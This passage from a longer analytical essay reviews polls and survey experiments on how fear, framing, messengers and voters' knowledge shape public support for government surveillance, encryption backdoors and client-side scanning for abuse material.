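In July 2013, for the first time in the series, more people worried about their liberties than about their safety. A month earlier, newspapers had begun to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency. The documents revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans who were under no suspicion. About a year later, the threat from Islamic State made safety the more common worry again.

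The timing strongly suggests that Snowden's leaks contributed to the change, but Pew compared its results with those from October 2010, so some of the change may have come before the leaks. Worry about civil liberties had also grown faster among Republicans than among Democrats, perhaps partly because of distrust of President Obama. Pew interviewed different people each time, so nobody can tell from these polls which individuals changed their minds.

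The question is also about current policies, and people learned in 2013 that those policies went further than they had thought. Someone could have moved from "not far enough" to "too far" without fearing terrorists less or caring more about privacy. This is probably the better reading, and if it is right, the reversal shows how voters can react when they learn of a downside that officials have kept secret.

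Fear faded more slowly on other survey questions. In 1997 about three in ten Americans told Pew that the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. The share was 55% soon after the September 2001 attacks and still 40% ten years later. Gallup asked whether the government should take every step necessary to prevent terrorism even if it violated basic civil liberties. Agreement fell from 47% in January 2002 to 25% in 2011. The two questions differ, and the gap between their results is a reason not to read much into any single percentage.

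Only a few polls tracked support for particular government powers over technology. Harris found that 54% of Americans favoured more government monitoring of mobile phones and email in September 2001, but support had fallen to the mid-thirties by 2004. Pew found that approval of the surveillance that Snowden revealed fell from 50% in July 2013 to 40% the following January. Half the public therefore still approved of the programme in the month when worry about liberties overtook worry about safety, which suggests that people can dislike the general direction of policy and still accept a particular measure.

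There is much less data on encryption itself. In a poll taken two days after the September 2001 attacks, 72% of Americans thought laws against encryption would help prevent another one. Senator Judd Gregg called for backdoors that same week but dropped the idea within about a month, and the Patriot Act, which Congress passed that October, did not include them. If fear alone could produce a backdoor law, it should have done so then. Pollsters have rarely repeated a question about backdoors or message scanning often enough to show how support changes over time.

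Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 11 attacks, when public support for the kind of powers it granted was near its peak, and renewed most of it long after that support had fallen. Officials can therefore gain a lasting power even if the public is frightened for only a few weeks.

### Do politicians know what voters care about?

Officials can exploit or answer a public fear only if they notice it. To test how well politicians know what matters to voters, Chris Butler and four colleagues asked more than 850 politicians in four countries to guess what share of voters had an opinion on various issues, using that share as a rough measure of each issue's importance. *How well do politicians understand what matters to voters?* reports that politicians shown two issues picked the more important one over two thirds of the time, compared with the half expected from guessing.

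Politicians tended to underestimate how much voters cared about issues that mattered less to the politicians themselves, and about issues on which they knew voters disagreed with them. Butler suggests that politicians who make an unpopular decision find it comforting to think voters don't care much about the issue. A minister who feels strongly about child abuse would thus tend to assume that voters do too, and might dismiss objections to message scanning as the worry of a few. The minister would be sincere, but would look much like a cynic to outsiders.

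In *Politicians are better at estimating public opinion when they think it is more salient*, Butler, Walgrave and colleagues (2024) asked 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland how many voters supported particular proposals. The politicians' estimates were more accurate on issues they believed mattered to voters, but not consistently more accurate on issues that actually did. Politicians seem to learn what the public wants when they expect to answer for it, and they can misjudge which issues those will be.

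The politicians answered on the spot, without the advisers and private polls that a minister would have. Fewer than one in five of those approached in Canada and Germany took part, and the proposals covered ordinary matters such as taxes and polluting cars. A home secretary planning a campaign about encrypted messages can pay for much better information, as the Home Office did for "No Place to Hide".

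## Experiments on fear, framing and support for restrictive policy

A government can test several arguments for a new power on the public first to see which works best. Researchers run the same kind of test in survey experiments. The main problem with the studies of Bush's approval is that other news could arrive along with a warning. Survey experiments avoid this problem because the researcher controls who hears the warning.

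Suppose a pollster splits 2,000 people into two groups by tossing a coin for each person. One group hears a question that mentions terrorism, and the other hears the same question without it. The groups will contain about the same shares of parents, anxious people and government supporters, and will also be similar in ways the pollster never considered. If support is ten percentage points higher in the first group, the mention of terrorism is almost certainly the reason, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points between groups of that size.

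Random assignment applies only to what the pollster varied. Participants bring their own fears, party loyalties and views of the police, so a finding that the more frightened participants also favour surveillance is only a correlation, even in an experiment.

### Mentioning terrorism

Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013) reports a survey experiment on 2,002 American adults in July 2013, a month after the first Snowden leaks. Researchers asked whether they would favour or oppose the government collecting data on communications. The wording of the question varied randomly in whether it mentioned phone calls or emails, whether the government would collect the content or only details such as dates and numbers, whether courts had approved, and whether the collection was "part of anti-terrorism efforts". Every version covered "nearly all" calls or emails in the country, according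 to the questionnaire, Pew Research Center's *July 11-14 and 18-21, 2013 Omnibus surveys* (2013).

Mentioning terrorism raised support for data collection by nine points, but Slate (2013) reported that even then only 35% were in favour and 57% were against. The most popular description, which limited collection to details rather than content and mentioned both terrorism and the courts, won 41% support. The least popular, which included content and mentioned neither, won 16%. Only about 250 people heard each of these two descriptions, so the true gap between them could be about eight points larger or smaller. Opponents outnumbered supporters under every description, so mentioning terrorism reduced opposition without creating a majority.

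Mentioning court approval raised support by 12 points, at least as much as mentioning terrorism did. Officials who want public support could therefore gain about as much by adding a safeguard as by citing a threat.

A separate survey that month found that 50% of respondents approved of the programme the government was already running. Pew Research Center suggests that people judge an existing programme more favourably than one the government might introduce. If so, officials could benefit from acting first and explaining later. But this comparison was not a randomised experiment, and the surveys may have differed in other ways.

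Siegel (2013), in *Will You Accept the Government's Friend Request?*, found a larger effect in an earlier experiment. In October 2008, Siegel asked 883 registered American voters whether they agreed with the government "monitoring internet usage". For a random half, the question included the aim of preventing terrorism. This raised support by more than three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Among people who never used social networks, the average answer moved from "disagree somewhat" to nearly neutral.

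The effect seemed to vanish among the heaviest users of social networks. Siegel suggests that they had already thought about privacy and were harder to sway. But only 41 respondents spent an hour or more a day on these sites, so the estimate for heavy users depends largely on the pattern among lighter users. The 2013 experiment also gives some reason to doubt Siegel's explanation, because age groups differed little in their reactions even though young adults used social networks far more than older adults did.

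Neither experiment shows that the word "terrorism" frightened anyone. When a question gives no reason for monitoring the internet, people have to imagine one, and it may be sinister. Stating a purpose tells them more about the policy. Someone who would accept monitoring to stop bombings, but not to catch people who download films, is judging two different proposals and may be calm about both. To find out whether an official gains by choosing one threat over another, researchers have to compare threats with each other.

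### Five crimes and one scanning program

In *Attitudes towards Client-Side Scanning for CSAM, Terrorism, Drug Trafficking, Drug Use*, Geierhaas, Otto and colleagues (2023) made that comparison for client-side scanning, the technology at the centre of the European dispute. They surveyed 1,062 German adults through an online panel that roughly matched the population in age, gender and home state.

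Participants read a short description of software that searches phones and laptops for files relevant to crimes and alerts the police. Each then read six scenarios, which varied in whether the software searched pictures or text messages, whether it searched the person's device or their cloud storage, and whether the police or a company such as Apple or Google investigated anything suspicious. For each scenario, participants said how much they would approve of the search if the aim was to fight each of five crimes.

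| Crime | Average approval | Odds of a more favourable answer, compared with drug use |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | 65.2% | 11.6 times |
| Terrorism | 61.2% | 7.9 times |
| Drug trafficking | 50.7% | 3.1 times |
| Tax evasion | 38.0% | 1.4 times |
| Drug use | 33.3% | 1 |

The odds differ more than the percentages because they describe how one person's answers change from crime to crime, after accounting for differences in people's general support for scanning.

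The intrusion was the same in every row. Naming child abuse instead of drug trafficking raised approval from about half to almost two thirds. Tax evasion ranked low, which fits the fact that tax evaders dropped off the list of horsemen. But people who think only grave crimes justify searching everyone's phone would also produce this ranking, and many judges share that principle.

No other feature of the scenarios mattered nearly as much. The odds of a more favourable answer were 1.9 times as high when the police investigated as when a company did. Participants hardly distinguished between searching a phone and searching cloud storage, although many security researchers object mainly to searching private devices. The scenarios did not include the fact that people can avoid a cloud search by turning cloud storage off.

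The researchers also tested the effect of arguments. Before the scenarios, 351 randomly chosen participants read the supporters' case, that scanning could solve or prevent serious crimes such as child abuse and terrorism. Another 365 read the critics' case, that the software was mass surveillance, that the definition of criminal material was too easy to expand, and that errors could lead to interrogations and blocked accounts for innocent people. The remaining 346 read neither.

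Among people who read neither argument, 51% of answers were favourable, compared with 50% among those who read the supporters' case and 48% among those who read the critics'. Chance could easily produce differences that small. The team had also found no effect in an earlier survey of 1,014 people, so it had made the texts more forceful.

Support varied with the crime named, but the added arguments had no detectable effect. The two were tested differently, however. Everyone rated all five crimes together, which encourages ranking, and someone asked only about drug trafficking might have given a higher rating. The arguments went to separate groups of about 350 people, so the study could have missed a shift of a few points. The supporters' text also added little, because the questions that followed it mentioned child abuse and terrorism anyway. It is more surprising that the critics' text had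 no detectable effect, since its warnings appeared nowhere else.

Perhaps many participants already shared the critics' worries. Geierhaas and colleagues asked the 848 people who had approved of scanning at least once whether they were concerned about misuse, and 54.6% said yes or somewhat yes, while only 18.3% said no or somewhat no. Although this is a loose definition of a supporter, since one favourable answer out of 30 was enough to qualify, many people who accepted scanning evidently saw a risk in it. Other participants had opinions that a short text was unlikely to change. Eighty approved of everything and 114 of nothing, and 89 of those 114 gave sensible reasons.

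The planners of Britain's "No Place to Hide" campaign were anxious to avoid a debate about privacy, but they probably worried too much if British voters resemble German ones. The campaign's strongest argument was child abuse, and once voters had heard it, a general warning about surveillance might have reduced their support only a little.

Parents were no more willing than other people to accept scanning for child abuse. If support came from fear, we would expect parents to be more willing, since they have the most to fear. Sympathy for victims or anger at abusers would explain the result better.

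A Dutch experiment partly addresses the objection about side-by-side ratings. In *Understanding public acceptance of data collection by intelligence services in the Netherlands*, Oomens, van Wegberg and colleagues (2025) gave 1,423 people six short stories each about the Dutch intelligence service gathering data. The stories varied the threat and five other features, such as how many people the service watched and whether it destroyed irrelevant data, which made it harder for participants to notice that they were comparing threats. Participants still found surveillance most acceptable against a planned terrorist attack, followed by a digital attack on the electricity network, the theft of trade secrets and the spread of disinformation.

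The threat explained 3.9% of the variation in ratings, more than any other single factor. All the story features together explained 6.3%, while participants' characteristics and attitudes, including trust in institutions and concern for privacy, explained 13%. A well-chosen threat thus makes surveillance somewhat more acceptable without turning most opponents into supporters. The Dutch participants were already inclined to accept surveillance, with an average rating of 5.2 out of 7. Even the least popular scenarios generally scored just above neutral.

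### Whether fear is what changes opinions

The political scientists Shana Gadarian and Bethany Albertson tried to make some Americans anxious by asking them to write down what worried them about immigration, then let them choose news stories to read. Participants whom the exercise made anxious picked more stories about crime and welfare claims by immigrants, whichever party they supported. But only the Republicans among them were more likely to remember those stories and agree with them.

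Gadarian and Albertson (2016), in *Anxious Politics*, conclude that anxious people want protection and trust whoever seems able to provide it. Both Democrats and Republicans trusted the Republican Party more when they were anxious about immigration. Worry about climate change instead increased support among members of both parties for Democratic policies such as stricter fuel standards. These results fit the theory of issue ownership, which holds that voters consider each party better at handling certain issues.

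Obvious attempts to frighten people worked less well. In the closing chapter of their book, *Anxiety and Democratic Citizenship*, the two researchers report that Democrats who wrote about their own worries moved towards stricter immigration policies, whereas Democrats who watched a threatening advert with scary music did not. They think people resist messages they recognise as attempts to persuade them. That is plausible, but the researchers ran the writing experiment in 2007 and the advert experiments in 2011, so participants were not randomly assigned to one or the other. Listing the drawbacks of immigration also reminds people of arguments against it, which could change their minds without any anxiety.

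In experiments for their book *Democracy at Risk* (2009), Jennifer Merolla and Elizabeth Zechmeister found less partisan resistance when they showed people material about terrorism. In a passage Schneier quotes in *Public Reactions to Terrorist Threats*, they write that people of all parties, both in the United States and elsewhere, moved towards protecting the homeland "even at the expense of civil liberties". News of a terrorist threat may have met less resistance because it does not look like a campaign advert.

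The material changed people's feelings modestly. It raised worry about future attacks by less than half the existing gap between American participants and the others (Merolla and Zechmeister 2009, *Web Supplement A. Supplemental tables, by chapter*). A single research session evidently affected worry less than years of living in a particular country.

Voters may also be responding out of anger rather than fear. WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025) describes experiments co-authored by the psychologist Alan Lambert, who argues that people respond to terrorism by wanting to punish those responsible. According to this account, earlier researchers had assumed that fear caused the political shift without measuring emotions. If Lambert is right, the second step of the satirical recipe for the horsemen, choosing a fear, needs a small correction. Anger would also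 explain why German parents did not stand out, since people without children can be just as furious about child abuse. But wanting abusers imprisoned doesn't obviously require supporting searches of everyone else's phones.

Experiments on cyberattacks test more directly whether a frightening event makes people accept surveillance, and their results conflict. In *Cyber scares and prophylactic policies*, Arsenault, Kreps and colleagues (2024) described different attacks to people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Support for surveillance varied by country, but did not depend on whether terrorists attacked by conventional or digital means, or on whether anyone died. Israelis were more favourable to surveillance in general, the British liked security cameras, and Americans were the most reluctant.

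Snider, Hefetz and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Experimenting with Threat*, which describes two experiments in which British participants saw news reports of attacks on critical infrastructure. Support for surveillance rose only when the reported attacks killed people. The two studies may disagree because they used different news reports or questions, or by chance. The disagreement is not between rival camps, since Keren Snider and Daphna Canetti worked on both studies.

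*Terrorism, Perceived Threat, and Support for Surveillance* (2025) describes an experiment in which 163 Israelis wore virtual reality headsets that placed them at a railway station. For 118 of them, the arriving train derailed and exploded while people screamed, and a news broadcast then said that either a bomb or hackers had caused seven deaths. The other 45 saw the train arrive safely.

Average support for surveillance was not significantly higher among those who had seen the disaster. For the bomb, the estimated increase was 0.14 on a scale from 1 to 6, with a margin of error of almost half a point, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Support among Israelis may also be hard to raise, because many already live with the threat of attacks and favour surveillance.

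Participants who saw greater threats to the country were more supportive of surveillance, by about 0.4 points for each extra point of perceived threat on a six-point scale. The researchers treat perceived threat as the key to how people respond to an attack. However, they randomly assigned who saw the train explode, not how worried participants were about national security. Many of the most worried participants probably favoured surveillance before they put the headset on.

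### Who proposes the measure and whom it watches

People's feelings about a politician can matter more than the details of the attack. *Security vs. civil liberties* (2023) reports a June 2022 experiment in which 2,045 Germans each read one of 108 versions of a text about an imagined terrorist attack and a plan to monitor phone calls, letters, emails and chats. The attackers could be Islamists, right-wing radicals or climate radicals. The text could also specify whether people like the reader were in danger, whether the Greens or the far-right AfD had proposed the surveillance, and whether it would cover every citizen or only suspects.

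Neither the attackers' ideology nor the statement about personal danger changed support for the plan. In the British data of Bove and colleagues, Islamist attacks raised the perceived importance of terrorism far more than far-right attacks did. These findings are compatible because voters can think one kind of terrorism is more important and still want the same surveillance for both.

Support for the plan clearly depended on which party proposed it. On a ten-point scale, naming the Greens as the proposer lowered average support by 0.5 points compared with naming no party, and naming the AfD lowered it by 0.9. The drop came from people who disliked the named party. They rated the plan about two points lower than other people did when the AfD proposed it, and 1.3 points lower when the Greens did. People who liked the party supported the plan no more than people who were neutral towards the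 party.

A popular party therefore added no support for the plan, while an unpopular one reduced support considerably. This evidence suggests that a minister would do well to let someone else make the case. The British Home Office did so when it brought children's charities into its campaign, though it may simply have valued their expertise.

Participants also cared about who would be under surveillance. Compared with support for a plan that didn't specify, support was 0.6 points lower for a plan that covered every citizen and 0.7 points higher for one that covered only suspects. Telling participants that they were personally in danger strengthened their preference for watching only suspects. An official who frightens people to win support for scanning everyone's messages might therefore increase demand for monitoring only suspects instead.

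This experiment is weaker evidence about fear in general. Every participant had to imagine a terrorist attack, so there was no calm group for comparison. The sentence about personal danger did not change people's opinions, but it also did not make them feel more threatened, so this result is little evidence of what real fear would do.

### When framing works and when it fails

In most of these experiments, opinions shifted when the text changed what people understood the policy to be. It mattered what the surveillance was for, whether a court approved it, how many people were under surveillance and which body was in charge. A more vivid description of an attack or an extra paragraph of argument often made no measurable difference. Most people have probably never formed a view on scanning software, so they judge it by its purpose and who will run it, and a more frightening story about the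 same crime changes neither.

If this explanation is right, officials gain more from choosing the right threat than from describing it in lurid terms. The explanation also makes framing look less like manipulation, because voters ought to consider a policy's purpose. Framing is more misleading when the stated purpose covers only some of the proposed power's uses, as in the ministers' 2019 letter to Facebook. Going by the German figures, the ministers would have found less support if they had led with drug trafficking.

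Fear and framing seem to have more effect when an issue is new, but not reliably. Gadarian and Albertson found that anxiety affected supporters of both parties in similar ways when a threat was new and nobody was openly trying to persuade them. Participants who were anxious about a smallpox outbreak, for example, became more supportive of measures designed by health agencies. Like smallpox, encryption is not closely associated with either American party. But scanning software was also new to most Germans, and the arguments for and against it had no effect.

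The evidence that trust in the messenger affects support is stronger. In the party experiment, a proposal lost votes when people disliked its sponsor, and in the scanning experiment, people preferred the police to a company. In the Dutch study, people who thought the intelligence service was good at its work accepted more surveillance, though researchers did not assign that belief at random. Trust in the bodies that supervise the service made no significant difference, which is odd given how much Americans cared about court approval. Dutch participants may have taken supervision for granted, since none of the stories suggested that it was missing.

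None of these experiments shows what happens when people hear both sides. The German participants read one argument or none, and the American questions about surveillance included no opposing argument. In work published in 2010, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied competing arguments, including some about the Patriot Act. They found that when days or weeks separated two opposing messages, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick with it.

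Officials have a reason to hurry, because an effect that fades within weeks lasts long enough to pass a law as quickly as Australia did, but not long enough to sustain support for the European scanning proposal through years of opposition. After the September 2001 attacks, few prominent Democrats or journalists challenged Bush's security policies at first, so anxious Americans heard few opposing arguments.

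A real campaign can also repeat its message for months, as News Corp did in Australia, which might produce a larger effect than the single text most of these participants saw. On the other hand, participants have to read the text, while many voters never notice a campaign. The policies were also mostly hypothetical, so participants could approve of them without facing any consequences. It is easier to accept a phone search in a questionnaire than to accept a software update that searches your phone.

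Published experiments probably also exaggerate the power of framing. In 2014 Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed up 221 studies from an American programme that runs survey experiments for academics. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies that found nothing. A large effect from one survey, like Siegel's, therefore deserves some caution. The failures deserve more weight than usual, particularly those from the German party experiment, whose design and hypotheses were recorded in advance, and from Geierhaas and colleagues, who also reported the null result from the survey they discarded.

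A further German experiment could separate some of these influences. Albert's *Public Opinion on Government Surveillance of Smartphones* describes a planned survey of 1,000 people in January 2025. It would vary whether the government monitors phones to fight terrorism or crime in general, how many people the monitoring might affect, whether a court must approve it and whether it uses artificial intelligence. The conference abstract reports no findings. The design does not test child abuse as a separate purpose, though it is the reason officials now give most often for scanning messages.

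## What voters know about security tradeoffs and how polls measure it

People can support message scanning in a survey without knowing what could go wrong with it. How much a government can learn from their support depends on what they know and how the pollster asked the question.

### What there is to understand

The best-known drawback of a backdoor is that outsiders may get in. Something similar happened in Greece in 2004 and 2005, when intruders secretly switched on software in Vodafone's network that was designed for lawful wiretaps and used it to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

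A government can also extend a search to new targets. The European Union requires airlines to hand over booking records, which software checks for signs of terrorism and serious crime. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) reports that Belgium has extended the rules to sea travel. Extending a search for known abuse images would be easier still. Whoever controls the list of digital fingerprints can add one for a banned political cartoon, and users can't tell from the fingerprint what the picture shows.

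The hardest drawback to see is statistical. A minister could truthfully call an image-scanning program 99.9% accurate even if almost all the images it flags are innocent. Suppose people send a billion images, of which 1,000 are illegal, and the program catches 90% of the illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It finds 900 illegal images but also flags about a million innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct.

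The false alarms outnumber the real finds because illegal images are so rare. Two changes to the example show what would help.

| Search (invented figures) | Illegal images | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's images, 0.1% of innocent ones flagged | 1,000 in a billion | 900 | About 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Everyone's images, one innocent image in a billion flagged | 1,000 in a billion | 900 | About 1 | 99.9% |
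| Suspects' images, 0.1% of innocent ones flagged | 10,000 in a million | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

The second row is closer to how fingerprint matching should work on known images, so the scientists' warning about mistakes applies mainly to new images. The third row shows the effect of searching only people the police already suspect.

A billion images is less than a quarter of the 4.5 billion photos that WhatsApp said in 2017 its users sent each day. At the error rate in the first row, someone who sent 1,000 innocent pictures a year would have about a 63% chance of at least one false flag. A company could have staff check every flag before it told the police, but at WhatsApp's volume they would look at about 4.5 million innocent private pictures a day. At ten seconds a picture, that would take about 1,600 reviewers working eight-hour days, which a large company could afford.

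Lawmakers and judges can overlook this problem too. Wernick and colleagues cite an estimate that the airline system would flag 500,000 innocent people a year in the EU even if it were 99.9% accurate. They complain that neither the law behind the system nor the EU's highest court addressed it. The court relied on human reviewers to catch the mistakes.

### What people know about encryption

Researchers have rarely tested whether people understand the drawbacks of security measures. They have more often tested general knowledge of computer security, and people have scored poorly. Pew Research Center's *What the Public Knows About Cybersecurity* describes a quiz that 1,055 American internet users took in June 2016. The typical participant answered 5 of the 13 questions correctly. Only 46% knew that not all email is encrypted by default, and 33% knew that the "s" in "https://" means that a site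 encrypts its traffic. On both questions, people were much more likely to say they weren't sure than to give a wrong answer.

People learn about security when they have to use it. In that 2016 quiz, 10% could recognise two-factor authentication, a login that requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. The share was 28% in a survey by Pew Research Center (2019) and 48% in Pew Research Center's *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech* (2023). The quiz covered only internet users, so the results are not strictly comparable, but the rise is large. Many banks and email services introduced such logins in those years.

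Encryption is harder to learn about this way because it works without the user doing anything. *In Encryption We Don't Trust* (Dechand, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2019) compared interviews from 2015 with others from 2017, after WhatsApp had introduced end-to-end encryption and told its users about it. Most participants were still unaware of it. When the interviewers raised the subject, most said they had heard of encryption, but only a few understood what it meant for them. *Models Matter* (2024) reports that end-to-end encryption was by far the most familiar privacy technology in its survey, but this shows only that people know the name.

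Some of the misunderstandings are directly relevant to backdoors. Wu and Zappala (2018), in *When is a Tree Really a Truck?*, interviewed 19 Americans by phone and asked them to draw how encryption works. The drawings varied, but all of them in effect showed a lock that only someone with the key can open. This is a reasonable picture of a locked file, where the same key locks and unlocks. It may also make a backdoor sound harmless, since many people leave a spare key with a neighbour. Participants thought companies commonly encrypted stored data, but that individuals who used encryption were paranoid or doing something illicit.

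Many people also think others can already read their messages. Abu-Salma, Redmiles and colleagues surveyed 125 people for *Exploring User Mental Models of End-to-End Encrypted Communication Tools* (2018). Three quarters believed unauthorised parties could read end-to-end encrypted messages, and half thought text messages and landline calls were at least as secure as those messages. The researchers worried that these people would not feel threatened by a backdoor because they would think they had nothing left to lose.

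*Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools*, an earlier study by Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues, had similar results from 60 interviews in Britain. The vast majority of participants did not understand end-to-end encryption, and most thought no tool could stop a powerful or knowledgeable attacker. Participants also thought a tool was less secure if its designers had published how it worked, because they believed security depended on secrecy. Security experts generally hold the opposite view, since outsiders can find flaws only in a design they can inspect. Two thirds of the participants were students, so other people may well know even less.

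These studies are small, but a much larger one also found much uncertainty. *A World Full of Privacy and Security (Mis)conceptions?* (Herbert, Becker and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 12,351 people in 12 countries, who rated statements about security from 1 (fully disagree) to 5 (fully agree). Nine statements concerned encrypted messages, such as the false claim that third parties can read them during transmission. In every country, the average scores were near the middle of the scale. Herbert and colleagues conclude that people hold few outright misconceptions but are unsure about a lot.

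That conclusion is plausible but not certain. The researchers reversed the ratings for true statements before averaging them with those for false ones, so someone who agreed with everything, or answered at random, would also have scored near the middle. Answers about encrypted messages were less consistent with one another than those on any other subject, which the researchers think may be because the subject was complex and unfamiliar.

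Wernick and colleagues came closer to testing whether people understand false alarms. They asked 1,550 Finns what false alarm rate would be justifiable in screening travellers. The public accepted 14.7% for air travel and 9.7% for sea travel. At 14.7%, the system would flag about 29 innocent people on a plane carrying 200.

The Finns may have meant what they said, because they trust their authorities unusually strongly and an extra airport check is often a small nuisance. They may also have found it hard to imagine harm to strangers, as the researchers suggest. In either case, the result counts against the expectation that the false-alarm argument will turn people against scanning. But a false suspicion of child abuse can harm someone far more than a delay at the gate, so people who accept the risk of a delay may not accept the risk of such a suspicion.

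### One phone and three polls

When people know little about a subject, a poll's wording can supply much of their information. In February 2016, pollsters with no obvious stake in the case asked Americans about Apple's refusal to help the FBI open the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone. Pew Research Center's *More Support for Justice Department Than for Apple* and Rasmussen Reports' *Is Apple Right To Challenge The FBI?* (2016) both reported a clear lead for the FBI, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll put Apple ahead.

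| Poll | What the question told people about the two sides | For the FBI | For Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | The FBI calls access an important part of its investigation; Apple says unlocking could compromise other users' security | 51% | 38% |
| Rasmussen Reports | Apple says the privacy of all its customers may be at stake | 50% | 36% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Apple fears demands in cases unrelated to national security, and openings for hackers | 35% | 46% |

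iMediaEthics' *Dueling Polls by Pew and Reuters/Ipsos* criticises both pollsters. Pew had already mentioned "terrorist attacks" in an earlier question and explained little of Apple's worry, while Reuters/Ipsos gave Apple's case at length and the FBI's not at all. According to Pew Research Center's *February 18-21, 2016 Omnibus Final Topline* (2016), 24% of respondents had heard nothing about the dispute. Those people were giving an opinion on something they had learned about seconds earlier.

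Pew also asked whether Apple should "unlock" the phone, but WGBH (2016) pointed out that this was not quite what the court had ordered. "Unlock" suggests opening one phone, whereas the dispute was about software that could work on others.

The polls differed in more than wording. Pew and Rasmussen Reports surveyed people by telephone, while Reuters/Ipsos surveyed them online, and Rasmussen Reports included only likely voters. Because respondents weren't randomly assigned to different questions, we can't tell how much of the gap came from the questions. Wording may still have mattered. Rasmussen Reports, like Reuters/Ipsos, mentioned only Apple's side, yet most of its respondents with an opinion sided against Apple. One possible reason is that its question mentioned privacy but not hackers. If so, Waldron and Lesmes were right that people respond better to an argument about security than to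 one about privacy.

Support for access was slightly lower when the question didn't mention a particular terrorist. Pew Research Center's *Americans and Cybersecurity* (2017) found that 46% thought the government should be able to access encrypted communications when investigating crimes, while 44% thought companies should be able to use encryption that the police can't break. Nextgov (2016) describes a survey by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, in which most Americans wanted companies to give the government access to encrypted data for national security. Americans also worried about the government compromising personal data, a concern that an official citing only the first answer would leave out.

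### Polls with a sponsor

Organisations that campaign for or against scanning paid for many of the polls about it. Reputable companies usually ran the surveys, so the sponsorship doesn't make the numbers false, but a sponsor decides what to ask and which answers to publicise.

The British children's charity NSPCC wanted companies to delay end-to-end encryption until they could detect abuse with it in place. In a YouGov survey of 2,125 British adults, completed in January 2021, 33% supported end-to-end encryption on social media and messaging services. Support rose to 62% for companies using it only "if and when they can ensure children's safety is protected", according to NSPCC's *Support for end-to-end encryption increases if child safety can be protected*.

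The condition removes the main objection to encryption but doesn't specify how a company could meet it. A privacy group could produce a similar rise in support for scanning by asking whether people would accept it if it never flagged an innocent person. The result shows that many people who hesitate over encryption don't object to privacy itself, but it doesn't show what they would choose if the condition proved impossible to meet.

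The child-protection network ECPAT wanted an EU law on detecting abuse material. Its *73% of adults believe children cannot safely use the internet* (2021) reports a YouGov survey of 9,410 adults in eight EU countries, in which 68% supported such a law and the use of technical tools to find the material. According to notes to the press release, the tools continuously check all users, who give up some privacy as a result. ECPAT doesn't say whether respondents read that explanation, so it's unclear whether the 68% had considered the loss of privacy.

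A second survey, ECPAT and NSPCC's *ECPAT x NSPCC Online Safety Poll* (2023), asked about the tradeoff directly. It found that 72% of 25,151 adults in 16 European countries were willing to compromise "some degree" of their online privacy if it helped protect children from abuse. The Commission's 2023 poll had also mentioned possible interference with privacy, and 89% still supported automatic detection of known images, according to COFACE (2023). These large majorities shouldn't be dismissed as products of clever wording, but "some degree" of privacy could mean anything from a fingerprint check to a stranger reading one's messages.

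In the ECPAT and NSPCC survey, support for requiring companies to detect abuse was nearly the same for public online spaces (77%) as for end-to-end encrypted messaging (73%). Detecting abuse in encrypted messages requires a company to change how private messaging works, whereas in public spaces it has to search what anyone can see. Some respondents may have understood this difference and thought it unimportant, but given what the interviews show about knowledge of encryption, it is more likely that many were unaware of it.

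Opponents of scanning also commissioned polls. The digital rights network EDRi and members of the European Parliament from the Pirate Party paid for a survey of more than 8,000 people aged 13 to 17 in 13 EU countries, described in EDRi's *Poll* (2023). 66% disapproved of internet providers monitoring their communications for suspicious content. EDRi's headline was that 80% would not feel comfortable being politically active or exploring their sexuality if the authorities could monitor them to look for child abuse. That question combines two different activities, and a teenager who is uneasy about either would answer no. It also mentions monitoring by the authorities, while the proposed law would have had companies do the searching.

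The largest of these polls is a November 2025 survey of 26,453 people by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). FRA advises EU institutions on rights, so it has a professional interest in privacy, but it is not campaigning for or against the law. According to its report *Encryption and concerns about access to private online communication* (2026), 77% said it was important to them that encryption protected their private messages. In the question, FRA first explained that encryption makes information unreadable to anyone except the sender and the receiver. It did not mention that the police can't read the information either, or that criminals also benefit.

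A majority can therefore value encryption while an overlapping majority supports searching encrypted messages. If the two surveys described the same population, with 77% holding one view and about 73% the other, at least half the public would have to hold both. This figure is rough because the surveys were two years apart and covered slightly different countries. Some of these people may believe that a company can search messages and keep them secure, as officials tell them. Others may never have had to choose between the two.

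The agency also asked people who they feared might read their messages without permission. Of those asked, 62% worried about criminals and 37% about law enforcement. This gives opponents of backdoors another reason to talk about criminals rather than the police.

### Would informed voters refuse?

Opponents of scanning often say that voters would reject it if they understood it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which argues against requiring access to encrypted data, reported in 2026 that support for backdoors and scanning fell in a survey of four Nordic countries when the questions spelled out the tradeoffs. Most respondents put protecting their data and devices ahead of detecting harmful content or stopping it from spreading.

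The centre's summary doesn't give the size of the fall, which matters because a drop from 75% to 65% would still leave scanning popular. The questions also seem to have presented the centre's main argument, that scanning requires weaker encryption, as a fact. Many researchers agree with it, and *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) calls lawful access incompatible with the confidentiality that such encryption provides. But supporters of client-side scanning deny it, so respondents who heard only one side were not fully informed.

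ECPAT got the opposite result in online discussion groups with 210 people in seven countries. Most participants hadn't known that software could detect abuse images or grooming. Once they learned about it, they were angry that companies didn't always keep it on, and they kept that view after hearing that it could scan their own data. Each organisation explained the subject in its own way and then found that people agreed with its position.

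Other evidence suggests that knowledge changes opinion little. In the German scanning experiment, the critics' arguments had no detectable effect and technical knowledge had a small one. In Pew's poll on the iPhone, people who had heard a lot about the dispute held similar views to those who had heard less, and education made a modest difference.

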